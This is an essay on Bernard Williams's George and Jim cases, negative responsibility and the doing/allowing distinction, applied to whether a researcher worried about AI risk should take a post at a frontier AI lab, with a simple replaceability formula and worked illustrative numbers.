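# Integrity, Negative Responsibility and the Job Someone Else Would Take: Williams's George the Chemist and AI Work

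## George, Jim and the idea of negative responsibility

The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) distrusted systematic theories of ethics and opposed utilitarianism in particular. In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), J. J. C. Smart defended the theory and Williams attacked it. Williams's half of the book contains two famous invented cases, one about a chemist named George and one about a traveller named Jim. George opposes chemical weapons, but an older colleague offers him a job working on them and tells him that a more eager man will take it if he does not. An AI company could make the same argument to a researcher who fears what AI may do.

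### Consequentialism and utilitarianism

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the usual version for single acts: an act is right if and only if the total good it produces, minus the total bad, is greater than for any other act the person could have done. Utilitarians are consequentialists who measure outcomes by well-being. The classic utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, counted pleasure and pain. Smart's version, act-utilitarianism, is concerned with each act's effect on the welfare of all human beings, or perhaps of all creatures that can feel.

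Smart did not expect to convince everybody, but he hoped to persuade some of the people who care about human welfare. He thought that someone who sticks to a moral rule when breaking it would prevent avoidable misery looks heartless, and so owes an explanation. George is open to this charge because his refusal may leave more weapons in the world.

To reject consequentialism as Williams defines it, one need only hold that the right act sometimes leaves the world worse than another available act would have. One needn't believe that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, and Williams doubted that anyone could have much faith in a list of such acts without supernatural backing. He gives the example of a man who must decide whether to keep a promise when several other people will keep theirs only if he breaks his. One can think that a world with more kept promises is better and still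 think that this man should keep his own. The value of promise-keeping doesn't imply that he is responsible for whether other people keep their promises.

### George

George has just finished his Ph.D. in chemistry and finds it extremely difficult to get a job. His health is not robust, which limits the jobs he could do satisfactorily. His wife has to work to support the family, which causes a great deal of strain because they have small children and severe problems looking after them. The effects are damaging, especially for the children.

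An older chemist who knows about all this says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George answers that he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man says he isn't keen on them either, but the job and the laboratory won't disappear if George refuses. He also knows that the job would then certainly go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along with greater zeal. He admits in confidence that he is offering to use his influence partly out of concern for George and his family, and partly because the other man's excessive zeal alarms him. George's wife, to whom he is deeply attached, holds views that imply there is at least nothing particularly wrong with this kind of research.

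George is poor and has children, so he is not the only one who would suffer if he refused. His wife doesn't object to the work, so he can't say that taking the job would offend the person closest to him. The man recommending the job is not enthusiastic about weapons himself, and wants George in the laboratory because George would work more slowly than the other candidate.

The older chemist is certain that the rival would get the job, but he calls it only likely that the rival would work with more zeal. George's acceptance benefits people outside his family only if both claims are true. If nobody else took the job, refusing would slow the research, and if the rival were no keener than George, accepting would help only George's family.

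### Jim

Jim's case has the same structure as George's but far higher stakes. On a botanical expedition, Jim arrives by accident in the central square of a small South American town, where armed men have lined up twenty Indigenous inhabitants against a wall. The captain explains that the twenty are a random group, and his men were about to kill them when Jim arrived, to discourage further protests against the government. As Jim is an honoured visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of killing one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen go free. If he refuses, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim has no hope of grabbing a gun and overpowering the soldiers. The captives and the other villagers understand the terms and are begging him to accept.

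### Negative responsibility

Both men face the same kind of argument, that if they don't do something disagreeable, someone else will, and the result will be worse. Williams traces the argument's force to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility, under which a person is as responsible for a worse outcome she knowingly fails to prevent as for one she brings about herself, even if someone else's act produces it. In his formula, a person knows that outcome O1 will come about if she does X, that O2 will come about if she refrains, and that O2 is worse than O1. If she then voluntarily refrains, she is responsible for O2.

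For George, X is taking the job. In O1, the weapons laboratory employs a reluctant chemist and George's family has a decent income. In O2, the laboratory employs a zealous chemist, the research probably moves faster, and the family is still in trouble. O2 is worse on both counts, so the utilitarian holds George responsible for it if he refuses, and tells him to accept. For Jim, X is shooting one captive, O1 is one death and O2 is twenty, so the utilitarian tells him to shoot. If he refuses, Williams says, the relatives of the dead will rightly tell him that he could have prevented it.

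Why should a consequentialist accept the formula? The reasoning takes only a couple of steps. She holds that what ultimately has value is the state of the world. The case for or against an act therefore depends on what comes about if she does it and what comes about if she doesn't. Once she has described those two states fully, it can't matter in itself whether the chain of causes runs through her own hands or through someone else's decision. (It can matter indirectly, for instance if the other person enjoys the killing, but then the enjoyment is already part of the description.)

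Williams also traces the doctrine to impartiality, which many non-consequentialists accept. They hold that a harm is no worse merely because it falls on me rather than on you. A consequentialist extends this from suffering harms to producing them, so that an outcome is no worse merely because I produced it. This removes the agent's identity and leaves "just a locus of causal intervention in the world". Williams thought this helped to explain why the theory strikes some people as more serious than its rivals, but he counted that high-mindedness as part of what is wrong with it.

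The formula is limited in two ways. First, "responsible" means only that a person must weigh the worse outcome when she decides what to do, on the same footing as anything she would do directly. Whether others should blame her afterwards is a separate matter. Second, the formula applies only to someone who *knows* what will follow from each choice. Williams deliberately leaves aside the question of how far a utilitarian must go to find out what she could prevent, though he calls it important. His stories don't require an answer, because George and Jim already know nearly everything they need.

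*Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), Pomona College's notes for a course on ethical theory, says Williams's complaint is that the doctrine of negative responsibility makes people responsible for too much, including what other people do. A familiar reply is that causing a harm is worse than allowing it, but Williams did not expect that distinction to settle cases as hard as George's and Jim's.

### Whether a utilitarian could tell George to refuse

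A utilitarian who dislikes the conclusion that George should take the job might look for further consequences that would change it. Taking the job could make George miserable, shut him out of more useful work later, or encourage other people to do the same. Williams is somewhat suspicious of this sort of argument. He says the evidence for such effects is usually weak, and that utilitarians accept weaker evidence for the respectable answer than they would for an unconventional one.

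Williams then considers the guilt George would feel if he believed he had done wrong by taking the job. A utilitarian who leaves this guilt out of the calculation concludes that George would have done the right thing. The utilitarian must then regard the guilt as based on a mistake, and can hardly be consistent in letting it overturn the result.

A utilitarian could reply that suffering counts even when it rests on a mistake, so George's belongs in the total. Williams answers by imagining a small racial minority that harms nobody, in a society where the majority is so prejudiced that just knowing the minority is there makes people very uncomfortable. If that discomfort counts like any other, the utilitarian calculation could favour removing the minority. A utilitarian who wants to avoid this conclusion has good reason to ignore any distress that people feel only because they hold views she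 considers irrational. George's guilt is distress of that kind, so she must ignore it too.

Williams says less about how George's example might affect others. He accepts that people copy one another and that this can matter, but he thinks harmful copying always involves a confusion. Anyone whose situation is really like George's would also do best to accept the job, so copying him does harm only when people wrongly think their situation is like his. In any case, George holds no public position, and other people have probably already made up their minds about weapons research.

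This seems convincing about guilt and fairly convincing about precedent, at least for an unknown chemist. It is weaker on the remaining effect, that the job might bar George from more beneficial work later. Williams mentions this possibility but gives it no separate answer, and a utilitarian could reasonably make more of it. She can't make much of it in George's case, because he has hardly any other prospects, but many people with real job offers have more.

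### What Williams concluded

Williams judges the two cases differently. In George's case, he writes that it is "not hard to see" that the utilitarian solution would be wrong, once one considers the projects and convictions that George's actions come from. He calls Jim's case different and harder, and supposes that the utilitarian is probably right there.

Williams doesn't argue Jim's case through to the end, but he names some questions that such an argument would have to address. One is how far a powerful objection to killing people is just an objection to their being killed. Another is how much it matters that the people at risk are actual and present, rather than hypothetical, in the future or somewhere else. Jim can see the people he would save, but George can't see whoever benefits from slower weapons research, and they may not exist yet. This may partly explain why the rescue argument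 persuades him less.

Williams's deeper complaint is that, given the facts as he tells them, a utilitarian will find both answers obviously right. He says that many people would wonder whether George could be right to accept, and that even someone who decided that Jim should shoot might well doubt that this was obvious. A utilitarian who has no such doubts must be leaving out something that other people take into account. Williams first describes this missing consideration simply, as the special responsibility a person has for her own acts but not for the acts of others. He connects this with integrity, by which he means acting from one's own commitments.

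Later summaries tend to soften the verdict on George. According to Pomona College's notes, Williams does not say utilitarianism necessarily gets the wrong answer in these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) warns against treating the stories as simple counterexamples, and quotes his later remark that any resonance they have "is not the sound of a principle being dented by an intuition". This is a fair account of his argument, since he was mainly attacking the way utilitarians reach their answers. But in the 1973 text Williams does call the utilitarian answer wrong for George, and his verdict on Jim includes a "probably" that the encyclopedia omits when it quotes the line. Someone could also agree with Williams that the utilitarian reaches her answer too easily and still think, after much more thought, that George should take the job.

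### The lab offer

An AI researcher could face a choice like George's. She fears that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models) offers her a post that would otherwise go to someone else. It may be a safety post, making AI systems safer, or a capabilities post, making them more capable, though people disagree about where the line between the two runs. A friend repeats the older chemist's argument that refusing would change little or even make things worse, because the next candidate worries less than she does. This is the replaceability claim. In Williams's formula, X is accepting, O1 is the post with her in it, and O2 is the post with the other candidate in it. If O2 is worse and she knows it, then under the doctrine of negative responsibility she is responsible for O2 when she declines. Her position differs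 from George's in ways that could matter. Williams conceded that his story arbitrarily restricts the alternatives, whereas she may have other good offers. Nobody can tell her for certain who would replace her or how that person would behave. And George wants nobody to do the research, while she may believe that safety work at the lab is well worth doing.

Real researchers face choices close to this one. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving a philanthropic funder, where he had spent years writing about catastrophic risks from AI, to help a frontier lab design the character of its Claude models. He took seriously the objection that people shouldn't work for such companies because they do more harm than good, by speeding up a race and eventually building systems that could destroy humanity. He thought Anthropic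 does more good than harm in expectation, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He also said that this question did not decide the matter for him, as long as his own work there would do good. The older chemist wants George to reason in much the same way, by setting aside his view of the laboratory and asking what his presence there would change. But the reasons Carlsmith puts first are what he could contribute and learn at Anthropic, rather than that a worse candidate would otherwise take the job.

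## Estimating what changes if you take the job

The friend who says someone else will take the job is making a factual claim, which the researcher can check, at least roughly, before deciding how much it should count. She can't assume the answer is the same as in George's case, because the two offers differ in ways that affect the estimate.

### How the lab offer differs from George's

George objects to the work itself. A researcher offered a safety post may think the work badly needs doing but fear the company she would be joining. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, takes the view in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that someone can do risk-reducing work even inside a company that is making things more dangerous overall. If the lab offers her a capabilities post instead, her position is much closer to George's.

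The older chemist wants George to take the job because he would push the research less hard than his rival. But a lab picks a researcher because it expects her to get more done than the other applicants. That is a reason for her to accept a safety post and to refuse a capabilities post. She could use the older chemist's argument to justify taking the capabilities post only if she planned to work slowly on purpose.

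George's laboratory also exists to do weapons research, whereas no frontier lab is trying to cause a catastrophe, and several say they want to prevent one. 80,000 Hours thinks an unusually responsible company could reduce the danger, for example by setting safety practices that its rivals copy. Anthropic wrote a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within a year or so. In an estimate of outcomes, a death counts the same whether or not anyone intended it. But the harm from a frontier lab is harder to estimate, because well-informed people disagree about whether a particular lab makes catastrophe more or less likely, while George can be fairly confident that faster weapons research is bad.

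George is also poor and has few other job offers, so if he refuses, he probably won't do anything very useful instead. But a researcher good enough for a frontier lab could usually work on the same risks at a government institute, think tank, nonprofit or university, where her work may be very useful.

### The difference made by accepting

The researcher wants to know whether things go better if she accepts, and by how much. A simple estimate needs four values and one probability.

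Suppose you have the offer and only one other candidate matters. If you accept, you work in the post and the other candidate works elsewhere. The total value is:

your value in the post + replacement's value elsewhere

If you decline, you work elsewhere. With probability p the replacement takes the post, and with probability 1 − p the post stays empty and the replacement goes on working elsewhere. The expected total is:

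your value elsewhere + p × (replacement's value in the post) + (1 − p) × (replacement's value elsewhere)

Now subtract the second total from the first. The replacement's value elsewhere appears once in the first total and 1 − p times in the second, so p times that value remains. The result is the difference made by accepting, D:

**D = (your value in the post − your value elsewhere) + p × (replacement's value elsewhere − replacement's value in the post)**

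If D is positive, accepting has the better expected outcome. Each value is the good a person's work does minus the harm, including later effects such as the skills she picks up. "Value elsewhere" must mean what a person *adds* elsewhere, because someone else might have done that job too.

The units below are illustrative. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the numbers only show how the inputs interact.

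| Post | You in the post | You elsewhere | Replacement elsewhere | Replacement in the post | p | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety post | 10 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| Safety post, better outside job | 10 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| George-type post | −4 | 1 | 0 | −10 | 1 | +5 |
| George-type post, replacement uncertain | −4 | 1 | 0 | −10 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first row, the researcher would do 5 more units of good in the safety post than elsewhere. So would the replacement, and there is a 90% chance of getting the replacement's gain if she declines. So D = 5 − 0.9 × 5 = +0.5. If her outside job is worth 6 units rather than 5, D falls to −0.5 and she should decline.

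The result is close because she is better than the replacement by 3 units both in the post, at 10 against 7, and elsewhere. If the replacement were certain to take the post, these advantages would cancel and D would be exactly zero. The small positive result in the first row comes entirely from the 10% chance that nobody fills the post. So when p is 1, being the better candidate is not enough, and she should accept only if the post adds more to the value of her work than it would add to the replacement's, which economists call comparative advantage.

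In George's row, he would do 4 units of harm in the laboratory or 1 unit of good elsewhere, so his own contribution to D is −5. But taking the job keeps out a rival who would do 10 units of harm there and nothing of note elsewhere. If the rival is certain to take the job when George refuses, D = −5 + 10 = +5. If the chance is one in two, D is zero, and if it is lower, George should refuse.

The rival's zeal matters as much as his availability. If he would do only 5 units of harm, D is zero even at p = 1, and if he is no keener than George, it is −1. (These figures leave out George's family. A utilitarian would add what they gain from his salary, which makes accepting look better.)

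A higher p raises D for George but lowers it for the researcher with a safety post. The replaceability claim, "someone else will do it anyway", is therefore a reason to take a harmful job if the rival would do more harm in it, but a reason to decline a useful job if a decent rival would do it nearly as well.

### How the estimate goes wrong

Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, comes close to setting p at 1. He argues that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no shortage of talented engineers who want to work there, so if a worried researcher turns down an alignment job, someone just as good will take it. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.) 80,000 Hours doubts this kind of argument. It sees high salaries and fast hiring as signs that labs are short of talent, and infers that one more willing applicant means more work gets done. It also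 thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor.

High salaries are weak evidence by themselves, since they also attract applicants. But a growing lab may well hire the runner-up too, for another post. The runner-up then works at the lab whatever the researcher decides, so the researcher's refusal leaves the lab one person short, and p in the formula is close to zero. p is probably high for a junior engineering job with hundreds of applicants and much lower for a specialised research post. The researcher could ask how long the post has been open and whether the team would hire two people if it found them.

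Halberstadt's claim that the replacement would be "just as good" causes a different problem. If p is 1 and the two candidates would be equally valuable in the post, those values cancel, and D is the replacement's value elsewhere minus hers. If she would do useful safety work elsewhere and the replacement wouldn't, she should decline.

In a reply to Halberstadt, a commenter called RationalElf says that labs sometimes leave alignment posts empty or fill them with noticeably weaker people. If equally good people did fill them, RationalElf argues, the people who worry most about AI would be free to do something else. RationalElf also thinks that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Encode, an advocacy group, probably reduce risk more per person than most labs' alignment teams. Both are short of talent, and probably only people who care about the risk would fill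 their posts.

Halberstadt answered that he was writing for people who would not otherwise do safety work. His own alternative is an ordinary software engineering job. With an outside value of 0 instead of 5, the safety post in the table gives D = +5.5, so much of the disagreement comes from assuming different alternatives. He also said that the replacement, though equally talented, would care less about catastrophe and so would do research that helps the current model get released, rather than research that might work on far more capable systems. This is a better argument than the one about talent because it explains why the replacement would be worth less in the post.

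The researcher may make up a replacement to suit herself. Unlike the older chemist, who knew George's rival, she usually doesn't know hers. If she lowers the replacement's value in the safety post from 7 to 4, D rises from +0.5 to +3.2 even though she has learned nothing. Other applicants for a safety post may well be worried about safety too, so she should assume that the runner-up for such a post resembles her unless she has evidence otherwise.

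For a capabilities post, the lab's choice is evidence that she would do more harm than the runner-up. 80,000 Hours points out that a job offer is some reason to think you would do the work better than the next person, which is bad if the work is harmful. Suppose she would do 12 units of harm in a capabilities post and the replacement would do 10, with the other numbers as in George's case. Then D = −13 + 10p, which is −3 even if the replacement is certain. George's argument fails for her because she would be more zealous than the replacement, or at least more effective.

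She may also overestimate her value in a safety post if she ignores the other effects of her work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, was developed partly to control models, but it also made them far more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. Critics of present-day alignment work see this as a general pattern. They argue that labs need well-behaved models before they can release them, so better alignment gets models out sooner, and that it may also prevent small disasters that would frighten people into slowing down. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but says that which research does so is very controversial.

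A harm that both candidates would do counts at 1 − p of its size. If whoever holds the safety post does 6 units of harm by speeding up AI, her value there falls from 10 to 4 and the replacement's from 7 to 1. D becomes −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1. The harm of 6 lowers D by only 0.6, because there is a 90% chance that the replacement would have done the same harm.

This supports Halberstadt's claim that the dispute about alignment research matters a lot to an independent researcher choosing a topic and much less to someone deciding whether to take a lab job. But the discount applies only to harm the replacement would also do. If the better researcher also speeds things up more, doing 6 units of harm where the replacement would do 4, D is −1.9.

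Speeding up AI is also not always harmful. 80,000 Hours describes how slowing down now could backfire, because computing power would keep growing in the meantime and progress might be faster and more dangerous when it resumed. Whether or not this argument persuades her, it is another reason to put a wide range around her guess.

If a well-known safety researcher joins the lab, other people may conclude that it is respectable, and some of them may apply. An unknown replacement would have no such effect, so this harm doesn't cancel out. In the first row of the table, one unit of it moves D from +0.5 to −0.5. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a November 2026 episode of 80,000 Hours' podcast, says that companies are scared of their staff deciding they are "the bad guys", because it would make hiring and keeping talent harder. He offers this as an explanation of why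 public criticism has worked. If he is right, a respected employee is valuable to a lab partly because she has agreed to work there, though nobody seems to have measured the effect.

She might add something for the chance of improving the lab's policies from inside, or for the chance that her refusal leads others to refuse. Both are easy to exaggerate. When D is as small as 0.5, almost any of these corrections can reverse the answer, so the formula is more useful for finding which guess the decision depends on than for making the decision.

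### What career advisers say

80,000 Hours published its guide in June 2023 and rewrote much of it in August 2024, drawing on three surveys of people it regards as experts. Its recommendation was "it's complicated". It thought some jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk were probably among the most valuable anywhere, for people who suit them. These jobs were in technical safety research, some governance work, the design of policies for releasing models safely, and information security, such as protecting a model from theft.

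But it said the vast majority of jobs at these companies mainly make the company more successful and bring powerful AI closer. It included sales, communications, fundraising, human resources and research on more capable models among these jobs. It advised readers to avoid them unless they trusted the company's leadership and structure enough to be really enthusiastic about helping it. It also suggested, as a rule of thumb but not an absolute one, avoiding work that speeds up progress towards transformative AI as a primary effect.

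The guide ranked capabilities work by how much it was likely to speed up AI progress, with building larger models at the top and work done after a model's main training lower down. Labs have since become much more dependent on reinforcement learning at that later stage, so the ranking is probably unreliable today.

An earlier version, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, was more encouraging. It said "many roles" had high potential to reduce risk, while the 2024 text says "some roles". It also listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to safety as an advantage, whereas the 2024 text says influencing the culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. By then, several senior safety staff had left OpenAI, citing a lack of support.

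One argument for taking a mildly harmful job is that it leads to a better one. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. One more person in capabilities work would therefore add about 1/6,000 to the total, while the skills and connections might make that person much more useful to safety later. 80,000 Hours was wary of this reasoning but wouldn't rule it out. A small share of an enormous harm can still be large, so the 1/6,000 figure is not very reassuring.

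In September 2026 the guide still carried the date of the 2024 update and still said the question was complicated. Ben Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, said the same in a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Your Biggest Lever*. He said that labs are among the best places to do alignment research and get it into products, but that Redwood Research, an independent group, has done excellent work outside them. He admitted that safety research sometimes speeds up AI, but thought a world without any safety research would be frightening too.

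Todd also warned that it is very convenient to conclude that your most valuable job is at a famous company that pays extremely well. He wanted anyone who reaches this conclusion to question their motives and have a concrete plan that must be carried out inside a lab. He said people who disagree with a company's mission tend to quit after only a couple of years. If so, the researcher should base her estimate on a couple of years of work in the post rather than a career.

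He also put a time limit on the argument from later usefulness. In his example, it takes four or five years to make up for a year spent becoming 20% more productive. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, published by 80,000 Hours that November, Rodriguez thinks the world could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months if AI research speeds up as some experts expect. On that timetable, it makes no sense to take a harmful job now in order to do good work in five years. Her timetable may be wrong, and she was urging people to move into AI safety generally rather than advising on lab jobs.

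Most of what is new in late 2026 is advice to people who already work at a lab. In October, 80,000 Hours (2026) told them to reassess whether their project was their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) or to keep it from going disastrously wrong, and to move immediately if it wasn't. Wiblin wants them to object loudly when their companies behave badly, and sometimes to quit and speak in public.

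80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells lab employees that their influence may soon disappear, and gives examples of people who used their influence after leaving. Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Examples like hers suggest part of a lab job's value can come after it ends, though 80,000 Hours chose people who had succeeded.

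80,000 Hours discloses a connection to Anthropic. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, which Carlsmith left), and a co-founder of that funder is married to Anthropic's president. Still, 80,000 Hours doesn't seem to hold back from criticising the company. Wiblin's episode attacks Anthropic at length for circulating a draft law that would make it very hard for the government to halt dangerous AI training.

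*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises against working at a frontier lab in every case. It argues that the labs mainly produce research that speeds up AI and that none of them is on track to make it safe. 80,000 Hours would also warn a software engineer away from most of the jobs a lab might offer, so the disagreement is about the safety jobs.

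80,000 Hours also gives a reason for refusing that the formula can't represent, whatever numbers you put in it. If you believe the work is harmful overall, it says, there is a strong common-sense moral case for not doing it yourself, even if it would get done either way. In the George-type estimate at p = 1, the harm falls from 10 units to 4 when George accepts, but George now causes those 4 units himself, and D gives them the same weight as harm caused by the rival.

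## Deciding whether you answer for what your replacement does

Nearly everyone who rejects consequentialism would object to weighing George's harm and his rival's equally. They think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and some add that the rival alone must answer for what he does. If they are right, George may be justified in refusing even when D is +5, and a researcher may be justified in turning down a capabilities post without working out who would replace her.

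### Two drownings

Rachels (1975) made the best-known argument against the distinction in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, while asking why doctors may let a suffering patient die but may not kill him. He imagines two men, Smith and Jones. Smith will inherit money if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the child in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones also stands to inherit and goes into the bathroom with the same plan, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches, ready to push the head back under if he has to, and the child drowns without his help.

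Smith killed the child and Jones let him die, but they had the same motive and aim. Rachels thinks Jones behaved no better than Smith, and that it would be grotesque for Jones to plead that he only stood there. He concludes that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. He suggests we think it does because the killings we hear about are mostly murders, while the people we hear of letting someone die are mostly humane doctors.

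The philosopher John Harris replied to Williams in *Williams on negative responsibility and integrity* (1974). In his later book *Violence and Responsibility* (1980), he argues that we are equally responsible for what we do and for what we fail to prevent. If you can change something, you also decide how it turns out when you leave it alone. Harris's reader, for example, could scribble on the page in front of her or burn it, and if she does neither, she has still decided what happens to it. He thinks anyone who believes that we shouldn't harm others if we can avoid it, as nearly everyone does, must accept that this includes harm we fail to prevent. On this view, George is as responsible for the rival's research as he would be for his own.

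Harris's page shows that leaving things alone can be a decision that a person may have to defend. Williams accepts this, since he grants that if Jim refuses, he could have prevented what Pedro does. But it doesn't follow that leaving things alone needs as strong a defence as acting. Someone who burns a library book seems to have more to explain than someone who fails to stop another reader burning it.

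The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* collects several replies to Rachels. Frances Kamm asks us to suppose that killing one of the two men would bring the child back to life. She thinks we could permissibly kill Smith but not Jones, so the cases are not morally equal. Scott Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and kills him anyway, and argues that this man is worse than either of the others. But we may be repelled by his cruelty in making sure his cousin dies, rather than by the killing as such.

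Shelly Kagan rejects the distinction but doesn't think the bathtub cases refute it. Rachels assumes that if a factor matters anywhere, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. That would follow if moral factors added up, but they may combine in a more complicated way.

Warren Quinn's reply is the most useful one for George. Quinn thinks that doing harm is harder to *justify* than allowing it, which doesn't imply that an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified letting die. In his analogy, the police need less justification than ordinary citizens to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a burglary. Smith and Jones have no justification, so we can't learn from their cases how much each would need. George does have one to offer, because he would do a smaller harm to prevent a larger one.

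### When a replacement is waiting

Kagan and Jonathan Bennett attack the distinction in another way. They argue that nobody can define it so that it both fits our judgements and matters morally. A natural definition is that you do a harm if it would not have happened without you, and allow it if it would have happened anyway. If that were correct, the older chemist could tell George that by taking the job he would only be allowing weapons research, since the research will continue without him.

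In Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample, an SS officer called Franz tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have tortured the victim in the same way and at the same time. By the natural definition Franz merely allowed the death, but he obviously killed the victim. Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's availability doesn't make Franz's act any less wrong.

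We might ask instead what would have happened if the person had behaved differently. Kagan points out that this test destroys the distinction between doing and allowing harm. If I watch Maude drown when I could have saved her, I count as having done the harm, because she would have lived had I behaved differently.

Bennett's own definition depends on how many of the other things a person could have done would have had the same result. If you pour salt on a slug, most of the alternatives would have left it alive, so your part in its death is positive. If you fail to move it out of the path of a car, most of the alternatives would also have left it to die, so your part is negative. Most readers conclude that this difference can't matter morally, because the number of alternatives seems irrelevant, and Bennett agrees. He thinks we judge killing more harshly than letting die because killing is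 usually easier to avoid, and that the two are equally bad when they are equally hard to avoid.

Howard-Snyder answers with an assassin named Sassan, who shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, watches from across the street. If Sassan hesitates, Baxter will shoot Victor. Nearly everything Sassan could do leads to Victor's death, so in Bennett's terms Sassan's part is negative, even though his bullet killed Victor. Bennett replied that Sassan at least made Victor die at that moment rather than later, but Howard-Snyder changes the case so that Baxter's bullet would have arrived at exactly the same time.

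George's rival and the other candidate for the lab post are both in the position of Hans and Baxter. "Someone else will do it anyway" may give the researcher a reason to accept, but she would still be doing the harm herself. This affects how she should use the estimate of D, in which a harm that both candidates would do counts at only 1 − p of its size. That discount is correct for comparing outcomes. But if doing harm needs special justification, she has to justify the whole harm, because she would do all of it.

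The cases of Franz and Sassan don't show that George should refuse the job. Hans would be no crueller than Franz, and Baxter would kill Victor if Sassan didn't. George's rival, however, would probably do more harm than George.

### Why harm you do might need more justification

Philippa Foot distinguished four ways to be involved in a harmful sequence of events. You can start it, keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped, remove a barrier to it, or fail to stop it. She counts the first two as doing harm and the other two as allowing it. Doing harm violates a negative right, a right not to be interfered with. Allowing harm can violate only a positive right, a right to be helped, which Foot thinks is generally weaker.

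Quinn tries to explain why rights to be helped are weaker than rights not to be harmed. If others could injure or kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you stood to lose, you would have no real say over your own body. It would belong to the community, which could use it for the best overall result. For your body to be yours, your refusal must sometimes outweigh other people's greater needs. Howard-Snyder objects that this shows only that some rights must take priority, and that rights over the upper half of the body would satisfy Quinn's argument just as well. Fiona Woollard answers that what is yours must be protected against other people imposing on it, and that doing harm imposes on the victim in a way that merely allowing it does not.

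This seems a fair explanation of why numbers alone don't decide such cases. It also suggests a difference between Jim and George that Williams doesn't mention. Quinn's right protects a person only against harm that she doesn't want, and the captives are begging Jim to accept his captor's offer. But nobody whom chemical weapons may injure has asked George to develop them more slowly than his replacement would, and nobody has asked the people who may suffer from advanced AI whether the researcher should help to build it.

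A sceptic could still suspect that our judgements depend on how a case is worded. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatments for a disease expected to kill 600. When one option would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody, 72% chose the certain option. Only 22% chose it when the same options were described as 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance of no deaths. The older chemist's argument depends on wording too. George prevents 6 units of harm if we compare him with the rival, who would do 10, but he causes 4 if we compare him with nobody doing the job.

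Kamm replies that people draw the distinction even when everyone stands to lose. Suppose poisonous snakes will soon reach a town, and you are driving five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom. You will arrive in time only if you drive over a healthy person who is blocking the road. Doing so seems wrong, although all six stand to lose their lives. Her example makes it unlikely that the distinction is only a matter of wording, but it doesn't show which description of George's job is right.

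### Pedro's choice and Jim's refusal

Many people would defend George's refusal more directly, by saying that the rival is an adult who makes up his own mind. On this principle, when someone's free and informed choice leads to harm, he is responsible for it and the person who gave him the opportunity isn't.

The principle that a later free choice removes all responsibility is too strong as a general rule. Someone who hands a loaded gun to a man who has just announced that he will shoot his neighbour can't disclaim responsibility for the shooting. The principle would also excuse George whether or not he takes the job, since chemical weapons kill nobody until somebody chooses to use them. A capabilities researcher could likewise say that her managers decide what to release. But some of the harm she fears may come from the behaviour of AI systems rather than from anyone's decision, and Woollard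 thinks that how the distinction applies to people who design machines depends partly on norms and conventions that don't exist yet.

Williams relies on neither this principle nor the distinction between action and inaction. He thinks the distinction has great moral significance but is too unclear to hold up in very hard cases. He looks instead at whose projects lead to the outcome. If Jim refuses, Pedro kills twenty people, but this follows from Jim's refusal only in the weak sense that Pedro wouldn't have done it if Jim had accepted. Jim doesn't make Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim that his refusal had left no alternative. Williams therefore thinks it is misleading to describe Jim as affecting the world through Pedro, and more revealing to see Pedro's projects as affecting what Jim has to decide.

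Williams can't mean that Jim has no responsibility for the twenty deaths. He says it would be no answer for Jim to call the killings none of his business, and he thinks Jim should probably shoot, which would make little sense if the deaths gave Jim no reason to act.

Perhaps Jim is less responsible for deaths that Pedro causes. We could multiply any harm done by someone else by a weight w, between 0 and 1. Jim should then shoot if 20w is more than 1, which means w is above 1/20. With the illustrative numbers for George and a rival who is certain to take the job, D becomes −5 + 10w, so George should refuse if w is below 1/2. Any weight between 1/20 and 1/2 gives both of Williams's verdicts.

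A general discount on harm that other people cause has an unpleasant implication. Suppose two strangers are in a river, one who fell in and one who was pushed, and you can throw a rope to only one of them. The discount would give you less reason to save the one who was pushed. That seems clearly wrong, because another person's guilt doesn't make the harm less worth preventing.

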